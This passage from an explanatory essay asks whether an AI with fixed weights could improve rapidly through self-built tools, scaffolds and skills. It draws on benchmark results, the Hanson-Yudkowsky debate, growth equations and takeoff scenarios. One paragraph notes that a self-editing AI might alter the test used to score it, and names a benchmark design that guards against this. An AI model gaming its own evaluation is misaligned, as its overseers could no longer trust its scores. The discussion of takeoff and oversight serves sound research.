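| SWE-bench, by DGM | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, by DGM | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, by MGM | the same test, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot, by MGM | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot, by HGM | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% |

Most of the gains carried over at least in part. The one decline, for HGM, is small enough to be due to chance. But all of these tests involve programming, so they are weak evidence about whether the same scaffold would help with other work, such as legal research. Researchers also disagree about how well a scaffold built for one model works with others. *CoTrace* (2026) cites work arguing that scaffolds are inherently specific to one model.

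Some of the largest gains were large partly because the starting scores were low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in DGM's starting scaffold, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse in MGM's than the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 50%. The starting scaffolds evidently held back the better cores. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made DGM's starting scaffold simple, and their best agent roughly matched the best openly available human-designed scaffold but trailed the best private ones. On a set of 60 SWE-bench problems, Xia and colleagues report scores of 50.0% to 56.7% for three scaffold-rewriting systems, including DGM and HGM, and 65.0% for their own agent, which needs no development runs. So far, automatic rewriting has mostly saved human engineers work, and it is unclear how far it can improve on what they would have built.

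### Rewriting the part that does the rewriting

In DGM, an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at changing its own program. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the original agent make all the changes, even to its improved descendants. Progress was similar to normal DGM at first but soon tapered off, so the improved agents seem to have been better than the original at making improvements.

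This works because the agent is tested on programming, and rewriting itself is also programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing code as a result. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the system also change the procedure it uses to propose changes. Over 100 rounds, with a fixed model, its accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted rose from 0% to 71%, though the first agent scored 0% only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. The system also learned to design better training goals for a simulated robot, raising its score from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a standard human-written goal.

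The system had added a record of past scores and a memory for lessons learned. To test whether these additions helped on a new task, Zhang and colleagues held the improved procedure fixed and used it on grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds it produced an agent with 63% accuracy, while the original procedure typically made no progress. But when both could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, the system that started from scratch reached 61% and the one that started with the earlier improvements reached 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier improvements saved time without clearly raising the final accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

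### The need for a reliable score

All of these systems need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb, but according to Ren and colleagues it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and discard the unproductive rules. Today's systems replace the user with an automatic test, so they work best in programming, where software can check whether a repair succeeded.

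Even a sound test gives noisy scores. Suppose 80 agents each have a 50% chance of solving any given task. On a test of 60 tasks, the luckiest would score about 65% on average. A system that keeps the highest scorer would appear to have gained 15 points when nothing had improved. DGM reduces this problem by retesting its best agents on more tasks. The safest check is a final test on tasks that weren't used to choose the agent, as in the transfer results above.

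The test may also reward the wrong thing. Zhang and Long (2026, *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*) examined the code of SkillsBench and found three tasks with faulty grading or an unclear definition. Skills raised scores on these three by 74.6 points on average, compared with 18.7 points over the whole benchmark. Leaving them out would lower the average gain by only about two points, if all tasks count equally. But an AI that kept the skills that raised its score most would pick those for these three tasks first. The reanalysis also weakens one piece of evidence against skills. Li and colleagues had found that human-made skills lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, but Zhang and Long found that none of these declines was statistically significant.

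An AI that can edit its own scaffold might also edit the test used to score it. *HarnessBank* (2026) guards against this by dividing the scaffold into a part that the AI may change and a fixed part that can include the scoring. Li finds repeated evidence that it is important to test skills before storing them and to repair them later, but nine of the 35 representative systems in Li's main table check new skills only indirectly or not at all. Li also notes that most studies report only a final score, so it is hard to see how a skill library develops over time.

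More changes don't always help, even when people approve them. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a commercial agent whose developers approved each change an AI proposed. Two rounds of changes raised the agent's accuracy from 82.4% to 92.6%. Two further rounds added rules for rare cases and made the agent worse, so the developers went back to the second version. Giving an AI more tasks to learn from doesn't reliably produce a better scaffold either, according to *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026).

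### Finding the right tool in a growing library

As the previous section described, choosing gets harder as a collection grows, and this applies to skills too. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, each with only one skill that suited the task. Performance fell mostly between 1 and 10 skills and changed little after that. The models seldom picked a wrong skill. More often, they used no skill at all, apparently because none seemed relevant enough.

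Models differ widely in how large a skill library they can handle. *SkillCoach* (2026) added irrelevant skills to a library, up to a total of 50,000, and recorded when each model's choices became clearly worse. This happened after about 26 additions for DeepSeek V4 Flash and about 195 for another model. A fixed-core AI would be limited by what its core can handle unless its scaffold narrowed the options first.

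As with the near-duplicate scientific tools, the similarity of skills seems to matter more than their number. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a model always chose correctly from 20 clearly different skills, but only about 95% of the time when some of the 20 were alike. Adding similar alternatives for each skill lowered accuracy further, even when the total number of skills stayed the same.

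## When tools help to make better tools

The strong claim depends on tools that help to make better tools. Long before today's language models existed, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how far the gains from such tools can go, and their main test case was a team of people.

### A firm that improves its own tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts, mostly from late 2008. In the first, Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. These relations can form cycles. For example, a lathe cuts the screws that position the cutting tool of the next lathe, so better lathes make better screws, which make better lathes. Tools improve fastest when the cycles are short and each tool helps the next one a lot. Hanson thinks such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that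 no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

Hanson then imagines a firm, UberTool, that claims to have found an unusually good set of tools that aid one another. It plans to spend millions improving them and to keep the main improvements to itself. It intends to work on whatever makes its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The potential profit is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify an investment. Hanson asks what evidence could convince an investor that the firm has even that chance.

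UberTool's plan depends on both secrecy and fast improvement. Tools can improve one another across an economy without any firm pulling ahead, because competitors buy or copy each advance. Hanson argues that leaked information, shared standards and reliance on other firms' products all narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The strong claim is only that the tools keep improving at a rising pace, so it could be true even if UberTool's secrets leaked and the firm failed.

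### Engelbart's team

Hanson's closest real example is Douglas Engelbart, whose 1962 plan for raising human ability with computers came up in the first section. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, Engelbart had the researchers use their own inventions and called this bootstrapping.

The plan won funding, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Hanson considers the conditions close to ideal, because Engelbart had seen very early that computer tools could improve one another in unusually tight loops, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson can tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

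Hanson doubts that Engelbart was missing a few key ideas, and thinks that even traveling through time to see modern software would have made little difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. In a text editor, for instance, somebody has to discover that users accidentally delete things and want them back.

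This is a single case, and it ended when the money ran out, so we can't tell from it what the team would have achieved in another twenty years. But if the tools had been doubling the team's tool-making speed every year or two, the speedup should have been noticeable within a decade.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", a later chapter of his book with Hanson. He agrees that Engelbart's team could not have outgrown the world, but puts more weight on how little the team's tools helped it make further tools.

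A tool can improve itself once and then stop, as an optimising compiler shows. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and an optimising one also makes the program faster. If it compiles its own code, it might become 50% faster. But the faster compiler still makes the same improvements to any program as before, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

Engelbart's tools also left most of the mental work untouched. With a computer, a writer can cut and paste instead of retyping a page, but still has to come up with good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing comes from the typewriter's limitations, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. This matters even more for inventing tools, because so much of that work is coming up with ideas, so people may become 20% more productive in the office but hardly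 any better at designing the next computer system.

The team's small size was a further limit. Suppose a group makes 1% of the progress it uses, and the rest comes from outside, such as faster chips and new programming languages. A private tool that makes the group 50% more productive then adds only 0.5% to its overall rate of progress. The group could sell the tool, but that would speed up everyone else too. Yudkowsky notes that the computer mouse did spread around the world, as part of ordinary economic growth.

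Yudkowsky makes an exception for a tool that is a mind. If such a tool could take over more and more of the outsiders' thinking, the group would no longer depend on them, and its improvements would apply to nearly all the progress it used.

Hanson does not see why AI should be different. If progress takes thousands of small insights from many builders and users, a small team of AIs needs them as much as Engelbart's team did. Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart needed so many people only because no machine could do their thinking. Both views predict that Engelbart would fail, so his failure doesn't show which is right about AI.

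A fixed-core AI only partly fits Yudkowsky's exception. It is a mind, and enough copies of it might do the work of the outside world's engineers, which would remove the 1% problem. But its tools don't change how it thinks, so it is still limited by the mental work they don't help with. The copies would also share blind spots, so a million of them might find fewer of Hanson's small insights than a million different people would.

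### The cascade factor

To describe how one improvement leads to others, Yudkowsky borrows a number from nuclear physics. The *cascade factor*, k, is the size of the further improvement that one unit of improvement brings about. If k is constant and below 1, a first gain g leads to a further gain of gk, then gk², and so on. The total is

g + gk + gk² + … = g / (1 − k).

With a first gain of 50% and k = 0.2, the later gains are 10%, 2%, 0.4% and so on, for a total of 62.5%. Yudkowsky's figures for a private toolmaker are 50%, 10% and 1%, which add up to 61%. In his figures, k falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

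| Cascade factor k | Total from a first gain of 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 500% |
| 0.99 | 5,000% |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A k below 1 therefore rules out endless growth, but the total can still be very large. An AI whose tools had a k of 0.9 would be strong evidence for the weak claim, even though its growth would eventually stop.

Yudkowsky (2008) uses a nuclear reactor to illustrate how much can depend on a small change in k near 1 (*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*). In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reactor at a k of 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. At a k of 0.9994, each starting neutron would have led to a total of about 1,700, and the reaction would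 have levelled off.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. Fermi's reactor grew slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that if k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Similarly, an AI that can build and test a new tool in an hour would improve much faster than a company that takes a year, even if each tool helped both equally.

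Inventions vary more than neutrons do. A programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and there is no common unit for comparing a compiler with a search engine. So k can at best be an average over many different inventions, and it may fall as the easy ones run out.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper sets out three scenarios for AI. If k is well below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder to find and progress fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, much as past inventions have. If k is far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. The argument for an explosion is that an AI can reinvest its gains in a larger brain, faster processors and better thinking algorithms, which humans have never been able to do. This argument applies only partly to a fixed-core AI, which could run on faster processors but couldn't enlarge its core or improve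 the core's algorithms.

### Growth when tools speed up tool-making

An equation can include time, which k leaves out. Let T be the AI's stock of tools, weighted by how useful they are, and suppose it grows at the rate

dT/dt = c·T^a.

The constant c is how fast the core makes tools when T = 1, and it stays the same because the core doesn't change. The exponent a describes how strongly existing tools affect the pace. Doubling T multiplies the pace by about 1.4 if a = 0.5, by 2 if a = 1, and by about 2.8 if a = 1.5. If useful tools get harder to find as the stock grows, a is lower.

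Starting from T = 1, the solutions are:

- for a = 0.5, T = (1 + ct/2)²
- for a = 1, T = e^(ct)
- for a = 1.5, T = 1 / (1 − ct/2)², which becomes infinite at t = 2/c.

The table assumes that the stock starts out growing by 10% a year, so c = 0.1.

| Exponent a | T after 10 years | After 19 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 148 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 400 | infinite by year 20 |

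Nothing real becomes infinite, so with a = 1.5 the equation must stop being accurate before year 20. Still, the core is the same in all three rows, so a fixed core does not by itself rule out runaway growth. A core twice as good at making tools would double c. That would bring the runaway forward from year 20 to year 10 if a = 1.5, but it would not cause one if a = 0.5.

"Growing at a rising pace" can mean that the amount added each year rises or that the percentage growth rate rises. With a = 0.5, the AI adds more to its stock each year than it did the year before, but the percentage growth falls from 10% a year at the start to about 3% by year 50. The percentage rises only if a is greater than 1. Even steady exponential growth can be slow. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without any explosion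 of wealth. The balance takes about 70 years to double.

To find out how strong the feedback is, we could give toolmakers much better tools and see how much faster they work. Yudkowsky (2008) tries this as a thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, using the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers design chips on computers. At the time, the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every 18 months. Yudkowsky guessed that if the engineers had to use computers from 1998, or could use computers from 2018, the doubling time would change by only about a month.

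A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would connect many old computers and pay somewhat more, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chips might be a real obstacle. Neither worked at Intel, and the guess covers only one of the engineers' tools. Taking away all their software at once would presumably slow the engineers down far more.

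The same test is possible with AI, and the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment in the previous section came close to it. Progress tapered off when the original agent made all the changes, but one such comparison can't show whether a is closer to 0.5 or 1.5.

### When part of tool-making stays with the core

The equation with a = 1 or more assumes that better tools can speed up tool-making without limit. Suppose instead that a tool initially takes 100 hours to make, and 5 of those hours go into work that only the core can do, such as deciding what to build. By Amdahl's law, the AI can then never make tools more than 20 times as fast as it did at the start.

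If h is the core's share of the original time, and the tools do their part T times as fast, the equation becomes

dT/dt = c / (h + (1 − h)/T).

As T grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the rate approaches the constant c/h. The stock of tools therefore ends up growing linearly, by 2 a year if c = 0.1 and h = 0.05.

| T | Years to get there | Growth per year at that point |
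|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 7 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 26 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 93 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 150 | 0.9% |

The first doubling takes 7 years, and the doubling from 100 to 200 takes 57. For about the first ten years, someone who watched only the total could easily mistake this for exponential growth. Fast early gains are therefore weak evidence that growth will stay fast.

The result depends on the core's work staying at 5 hours. If tools gradually took over that work too, halving it whenever the stock doubled, growth would be exponential again. That may happen for some of the core's work, but perhaps not for judging which problems matter.

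The core's decisions could also become more useful. A programmer still makes one decision at a time, but one line in a modern programming language can do what once took hundreds of machine instructions. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. If each tool the core designs is more useful than the last, T can grow at an increasing rate even though the core designs the same number of tools each year. But each further tool may take more thought because the obvious ones already exist, and growth would then be slower than linear.

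### Running the same core on better chips

Better tools could also let the core run faster. *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a scenario in which Intel's researchers are software and, like the rest of the economy, run on the chips they design. The researchers think faster with each generation of chips but don't become any smarter, and equally fast robots do their physical work.

Suppose it always takes the researchers 18 months of their own time to double the speed of the chips they run on. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes only 9 months of outside time, and the one after that takes 4.5. Since 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, there would in theory be infinitely many doublings within three years. Physical limits would prevent this, and Yudkowsky says the scenario is not at all realistic, but it shows the difference between running on computers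 and merely using them. Chips from six doublings ahead would make these researchers progress 64 times as fast, while Yudkowsky expected better desktop computers to make hardly any difference to Intel's human engineers.

The scenario matters for the strong claim because a language model is already software. Faster chips leave its weights unchanged, so it still counts as a fixed-core AI, but it thinks faster and c goes up. Running more copies also raises c. Each tool would still need the same amount of core work, but the work that took 5 hours might take a few minutes.

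In the real world, people have to build factories before the new chips exist, and robots are not speeding up along with the chips. The AI would think faster, but construction and experiments would take about as long as before, and they would then limit the rate of progress. Hanson, commenting on the post, also called the model extremely stark because it omits things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include.

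### The human record

People are the best available precedent for an AI that cannot redesign itself but can improve its tools. Human brains have changed little since farming began more than 10,000 years ago, while tools, writing and institutions have changed enormously. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* outlines how one development led to another. Farmers stayed in one place and traded regularly, which led to records of debts and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which allowed some people to specialise in a single subject. Writing and specialisation made it easier to invent further tools.

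*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* notes that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially in recent decades. If a fixed amount of brain work per invention had limited human progress, as in the Amdahl equation, growth would have become linear long ago. So it seems that tools have taken over more of the work, each invention has become more valuable, or more people have been inventing things.

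There certainly are more people. The world had a few million inhabitants before farming and has more than eight billion now, so the number of human "cores" has risen more than a thousandfold. The growth equation can take this into account. If N is the number of people, then

dT/dt = c·N·T^a.

Suppose better tools produce more food, so that N grows in proportion to T. The exponent then rises from a to a + 1. If a = 0.5, for example, the percentage growth of tools would decline with a fixed number of people, but a population that grew with its tools would be on the runaway path, with an exponent of 1.5. People's ability to use tools is the same in both cases.

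This probably overstates the effect, because more people don't produce proportionally more ideas. Farming supported a hundred times as many people, but Yudkowsky doubts that they did a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing and telephones. More recently, population growth has slowed in many rich countries even as their tools have improved. Still, because the population grew, we can't tell from human history what a constant number of brains would have achieved with better and better tools. An AI's equivalent of population growth would be running more copies of itself, so history supports the strong claim better for an AI that can multiply than for one limited to a fixed amount of hardware.

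Human progress was also very slow by the standards of AI forecasts, in large part because each round of toolmaking took so long. People have to study for years before they can improve on what others have done, and for most of history inventions spread only as fast as people could travel. An AI can copy a working program in seconds, so it could complete many more rounds in the same time, even if each new tool helped it no more than a new tool helps a person. It would gain much less where progress depends on growing crops, testing drugs or building power stations.

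The comparison with humans also makes the AI look better than it should, because each human brain changes as it learns, even though the brain's basic design has stayed the same. A mathematician's training alters the connections between neurons, so centuries of mathematics become part of how that person thinks. A fixed-core AI can only keep notes and reread them. An AI that kept training with the same architecture would be more like a person, but the definition of a fixed core rules out further training.

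*When Machines Improve Machines*, by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same history. It argues that machines that improve machines would be nothing new, because the newest tools have always helped to build the next ones. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that Intel was already a self-improving "superintelligence" made up of people and computers. Intel's chips improved the computers used to design its next chips, yet its growth slowed as it became larger, as Google's did. Vinding adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon run into other limits, such as hardware production and energy.

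Intel and Google also slowed down for reasons that have little to do with tool-making. A company that already supplies most of its market can't keep doubling its sales, however good its engineers are. The point about other limits is stronger. If software became nearly free, the speed of AI progress would depend on factories and power plants, and the AI would have to improve those as well. Vinding accepts that the growth rate of the world economy has jumped before, so the argument makes another jump look doubtful but doesn't rule it out.

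### Whether intelligence lies mostly outside the brain

How far the human record applies to AI depends partly on whether human progress came from brains or from everything around them. François Chollet, creator of the AI programming library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, including books, computers, mathematics and other people. He thought a clever human who grew up in the jungle would be little more than a hairless ape. In his view, our ability to solve problems has been improving for thousands of years because our shared tools have improved, and brains were never a significant bottleneck. He concluded that better brains would not change the pattern of progress, which he described as roughly linear.

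Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He tests many of Chollet's arguments by applying them to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is also part of a larger system and depends on its surroundings, yet humans can do vastly more. So the same facts about humans can't show that nothing could outperform them.

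The two examples are compatible. The human in the jungle achieves little without tools and culture despite having a good brain, and the chimpanzee achieves little even with them because its brain isn't good enough. So it may not make sense to ask how much of human ability comes from the brain and how much from tools and culture, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Lengthening a rectangle increases its area even if its width is fixed, and an AI with a fixed core could likewise keep gaining from better tools if its core was good enough to use them.

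To test the claim that brains were never a bottleneck, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but can't run new physics or biology experiments. Progress might then be only 50 times as fast, which would still be a huge change. Yudkowsky guesses that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of at most 5. In the growth equation, if a thousandfold increase in T made tool-making 5 times as fast, the exponent a would be about 0.23, far too low for runaway growth. These numbers are guesses, and processors are only one of researchers' tools, but the guesses suggest why Yudkowsky expects much more from an AI that improves its own thinking than from one that only gets better equipment.

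They also disagreed about whether progress has been linear. Chollet argued that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output has grown nonlinearly over almost any timescale, but he broadly agreed that recent science has not accelerated. Output can grow exponentially while discoveries arrive at a steady rate, because each discovery makes more people more productive. Whether the human loop looks linear or exponential therefore depends on what we count, and the same is true of T in the growth equations.

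Yudkowsky blames the lack of acceleration in science largely on bureaucracy, which he thinks a single well-coordinated AI would avoid. Chollet blames bottlenecks that would affect any system, such as the growing amount that each researcher has to learn before contributing anything new. Chollet's explanation is more worrying for a fixed-core AI. Such an AI could search the literature much faster than a person, but its context window might eventually limit it if new ideas required connecting more and more earlier results at once.

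Yudkowsky also asks why an AI with a fast, constant connection to its own tools should progress as slowly as people do. A person has to read a screen and type, while an AI can call a hundred programs in the time it takes someone to open one. This is a good reason to expect shorter rounds, but it doesn't show that each round would lead to a larger improvement than it does for people.

Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that surpassed all human knowledge of the game after three days of playing against itself. It improved by changing its own weights, so it is an example of a tool that a fixed-core AI might train, not of a fixed-core AI.

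In a later post, Chollet argued that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed, memory and recall from external tools. Towell replies in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that storing information is different from thinking about it all at once. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook but can consider only about seven together, and will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered at once. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another. People spent decades trying to predict the shapes of proteins, with help from supercomputers, before the AI program AlphaFold succeeded.

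But AlphaFold is an external tool, and people built it without being able to follow how it reaches its predictions. Biologists can now look up a protein's shape and use it to plan an experiment, although their brains are no better at considering thousands of interactions at once. A core can therefore build tools that do kinds of thinking it can't do itself. To support the strong claim, such tools would also have to be good at inventing further tools, and predicting protein shapes helps very little with that.

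## What tool gains imply for the speed of takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it would take weeks, years or decades. How tools would affect its speed depends largely on whether they provide a one-time gain or continuing gains.

### A jump or a faster rate of growth

If an AI's capability doubles every year on some suitable scale, a large set of new tools might quadruple that capability without changing the growth rate. The tools might instead add nothing at first but cut the doubling time to six months.

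| Years | No new tools | One fourfold jump | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,048,576 |

The jump puts the AI two years ahead of schedule, and it stays exactly two years ahead. The AI that grows faster is behind the one that jumped at first, catches up after two years, when both are at 16, and then moves far ahead. Someone who measured them only at the two-year point could not tell which was which.

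An AI that starts using existing software gets a jump in capability. Programmers have spent decades writing compilers, databases, solvers and simulators, and an AI that reached general competence could start using them about as fast as it could read the manuals. The gain would end once it was using all the tools it found useful. After that, it would need new tools to gain more, and whether those came at an increasing rate depends on the growth equations in the previous section.

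On HLE and Chartography, tools were worth between nine months and two years of progress in cores, so an AI that got all its tools in one day might make roughly that much progress that day. Whether this took it far beyond human level would depend mostly on how close it already was.

The jump in capability from tools would be largest if developers built a core in isolation and connected it to tools afterwards. But developers now train models to use tools before release, so most of the gain comes gradually, with each new model, and is already included in the published scores.

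An AI's capabilities could still jump when someone lets it use something that was previously off limits. Access to a company's records, a laboratory's instruments or a bank account could each add a lot immediately.

A better core can also let an AI use tools it already had but couldn't use well, as when Claude's score on AutomationBench tripled between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Much office software works in similar ways, so a core that learns to use one program well can probably use many others. This could look like a sudden gain from tools, but an AI with a fixed core would get it only if someone adapted the tools to it.

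In real data, a jump is hard to tell from faster growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for a burst of progress that included Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic may have caught up after lagging behind. It may also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which brings future capabilities forward but can't continue at the same pace. Either would be a jump. The burst would reflect faster growth if models were acquiring general skills for working as agents, or if AI had made Anthropic's researchers about three times as productive, which Todd doubts.

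The research group Epoch AI has a longer record, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the speedup is mainly evidence about better cores.

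A higher rate may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast of the length of the tasks AI can complete, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. If growth speeds up for three years and then returns to its old rate, the lasting effect is the same as a large jump.

### The advantage over people who have the same tools

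A tenfold gain over the bare core may be a small gain over everyone else. Let A be an AI's productivity without tools and H a person's, and suppose that tools multiply them by m_A and m_H. The AI's advantage over the person is then

(A / H) × (m_A / m_H).

If tools make the AI 10 times as productive and a person 8 times as productive, the AI's advantage over the person grows only by a factor of 1.25. Part of the AI's gain is catching up with people, who have used tools like spreadsheets for forty years.

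The tenfold figure matters for how much the AI can get done, whatever tools others have. The ratio matters for whether one AI could outcompete everybody else, and it may be close to 1 against a rival AI with access to the same tools. A private tool would raise the ratio only until competitors copied the tool or bought something similar, which was Hanson's objection to UberTool's plan.

An AI would still have some advantages that people can't easily match, such as the speed at which it can use tools. Suppose a job needs 200 tool calls that each run for a second. If a person needs 30 seconds to type each request and read the result, the job takes about an hour and three quarters. If an AI needs two seconds, it finishes in ten minutes. But if each call starts an hour-long simulation that depends on the one before, both need about 200 hours, and the AI finishes less than 1% sooner.

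An AI can also pass on a new tool with very little effort. A firm that trains 1,000 accountants for ten hours each on new software uses 10,000 working hours. To equip 1,000 copies of an AI, the scaffold only has to add a description of the tool to each copy's instructions. But faults in a tool spread just as easily. If all the copies had relied on the version of Lean with the faulty kernel, they could all have accepted the same false proof.

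Finally, an AI could build tools too complex for people to operate, such as a simulator with ten thousand settings. People could still use the simulator through another AI that chose the settings, just as they already use the verdict on a 17-million-line proof that nobody can read. So such tools would give the AI an advantage mainly over people who work without AI.

A fixed-core AI can improve only its tools, while its rivals can also get better cores. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate, based on 2012 to 2023, was about threefold a year. At the newer rates, a developer with a tenth of the compute could match a given core after seven to ten months, compared with about two years at the older rate. To stay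 ahead for longer, a fixed-core AI would need tools that improved faster than its rivals' tools and cores together.

### Drexler's takeoff without self-redesign

An AI that never changes itself could still be part of a rapid takeoff. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how this could happen in a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), where a service is a system that performs a task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit.

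AI development also consists of tasks, including system design, training, testing and upgrades, and Drexler expects developers to automate more and more of them. A translation company might use one service to clean its data, another to propose network designs and a third to test the results. The finished translator would have no information about its own design. But advances in AI would also improve the data-cleaning, design and testing services, so the next translator would take less time to build. This improvement is recursive, because each round makes the next easier, but it happens across a field of separate systems.

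At the limit of this approach, the services would include one that develops a new service for any task that comes up. Drexler regards this as general intelligence, even though no single system needs to have all the abilities. AI development of this kind can produce agents, but its progress doesn't depend on them. Drexler therefore thinks automating research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that self-transforming agents have no natural role in it. People could guide and monitor the work from outside the central research loop, so basic research could be fast without escaping human oversight. Services that act in the world would raise further concerns.

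CAIS shows that "no AI redesigns itself" and "the core stays fixed" are different assumptions. In Drexler's model, each translator may stay as it is, but a better one replaces it. The model therefore offers little support for the strong claim, which is about a single core that nobody replaces. It suggests that banning self-redesign might hardly slow AI progress if developers could still build new models.

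One objection is that somebody has to divide a large job among services and combine the results. If people do this, their time limits the pace. If an AI does it for every kind of job, it starts to look like the general agent that Drexler's model was meant to do without. Drexler answers that high-level design and planning also break down into distinct subtasks, none of which requires an agent with its own goals. Since then, developers have mostly trained a few general models instead, each of which can translate, program and keep accounts, and given them tools. Still, these models often work as Drexler described, on limited tasks that people set, without changing their own weights.

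Another objection is economic. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argued that systems that choose their own actions would beat systems that only answer questions, because they need less supervision and can decide for themselves what to learn, compute or look up. Drexler thinks services can deliver the same value as general agents, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. The success of coding agents that work for hours supports Branwen on long tasks, but it is weaker evidence about strategic decisions.

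Drexler also concedes that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents. But the world would already have superintelligent services by then, and Drexler thinks they would leave less reason to build a strongly self-modifying agent.

### From making tools to making the next core

The assumption of a fixed core may not be stable, because AI research is partly software engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, and an AI that makes good software tools can help with much of this. The effect on cores could come about as follows:

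1. An AI writes a faster program for some calculation.
2. Its developer uses the program to train models.
3. Training becomes cheaper, so the developer can run more experiments or train a larger model.
4. The next core is better and writes better programs.

The AI's own core never changes in this process. It is simply no longer the newest one.

Whether the assumption continues to hold therefore depends on why the AI can't redesign itself. An AI without access to its weights can still write code for people who have access. An AI that lacks the skill to design a better model can still save time for researchers who have it. A rule against self-redesign would also need to cover help with AI research. A core would remain the best available only if it were already as good as possible, and even then better chips might allow a larger one.

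Google DeepMind announced a real example, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. People give the system a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models suggest changes, the scaffold runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. The models' weights don't change during this search. One resulting program schedules work in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another made a component of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that the component had accounted for only about 5% of that time.

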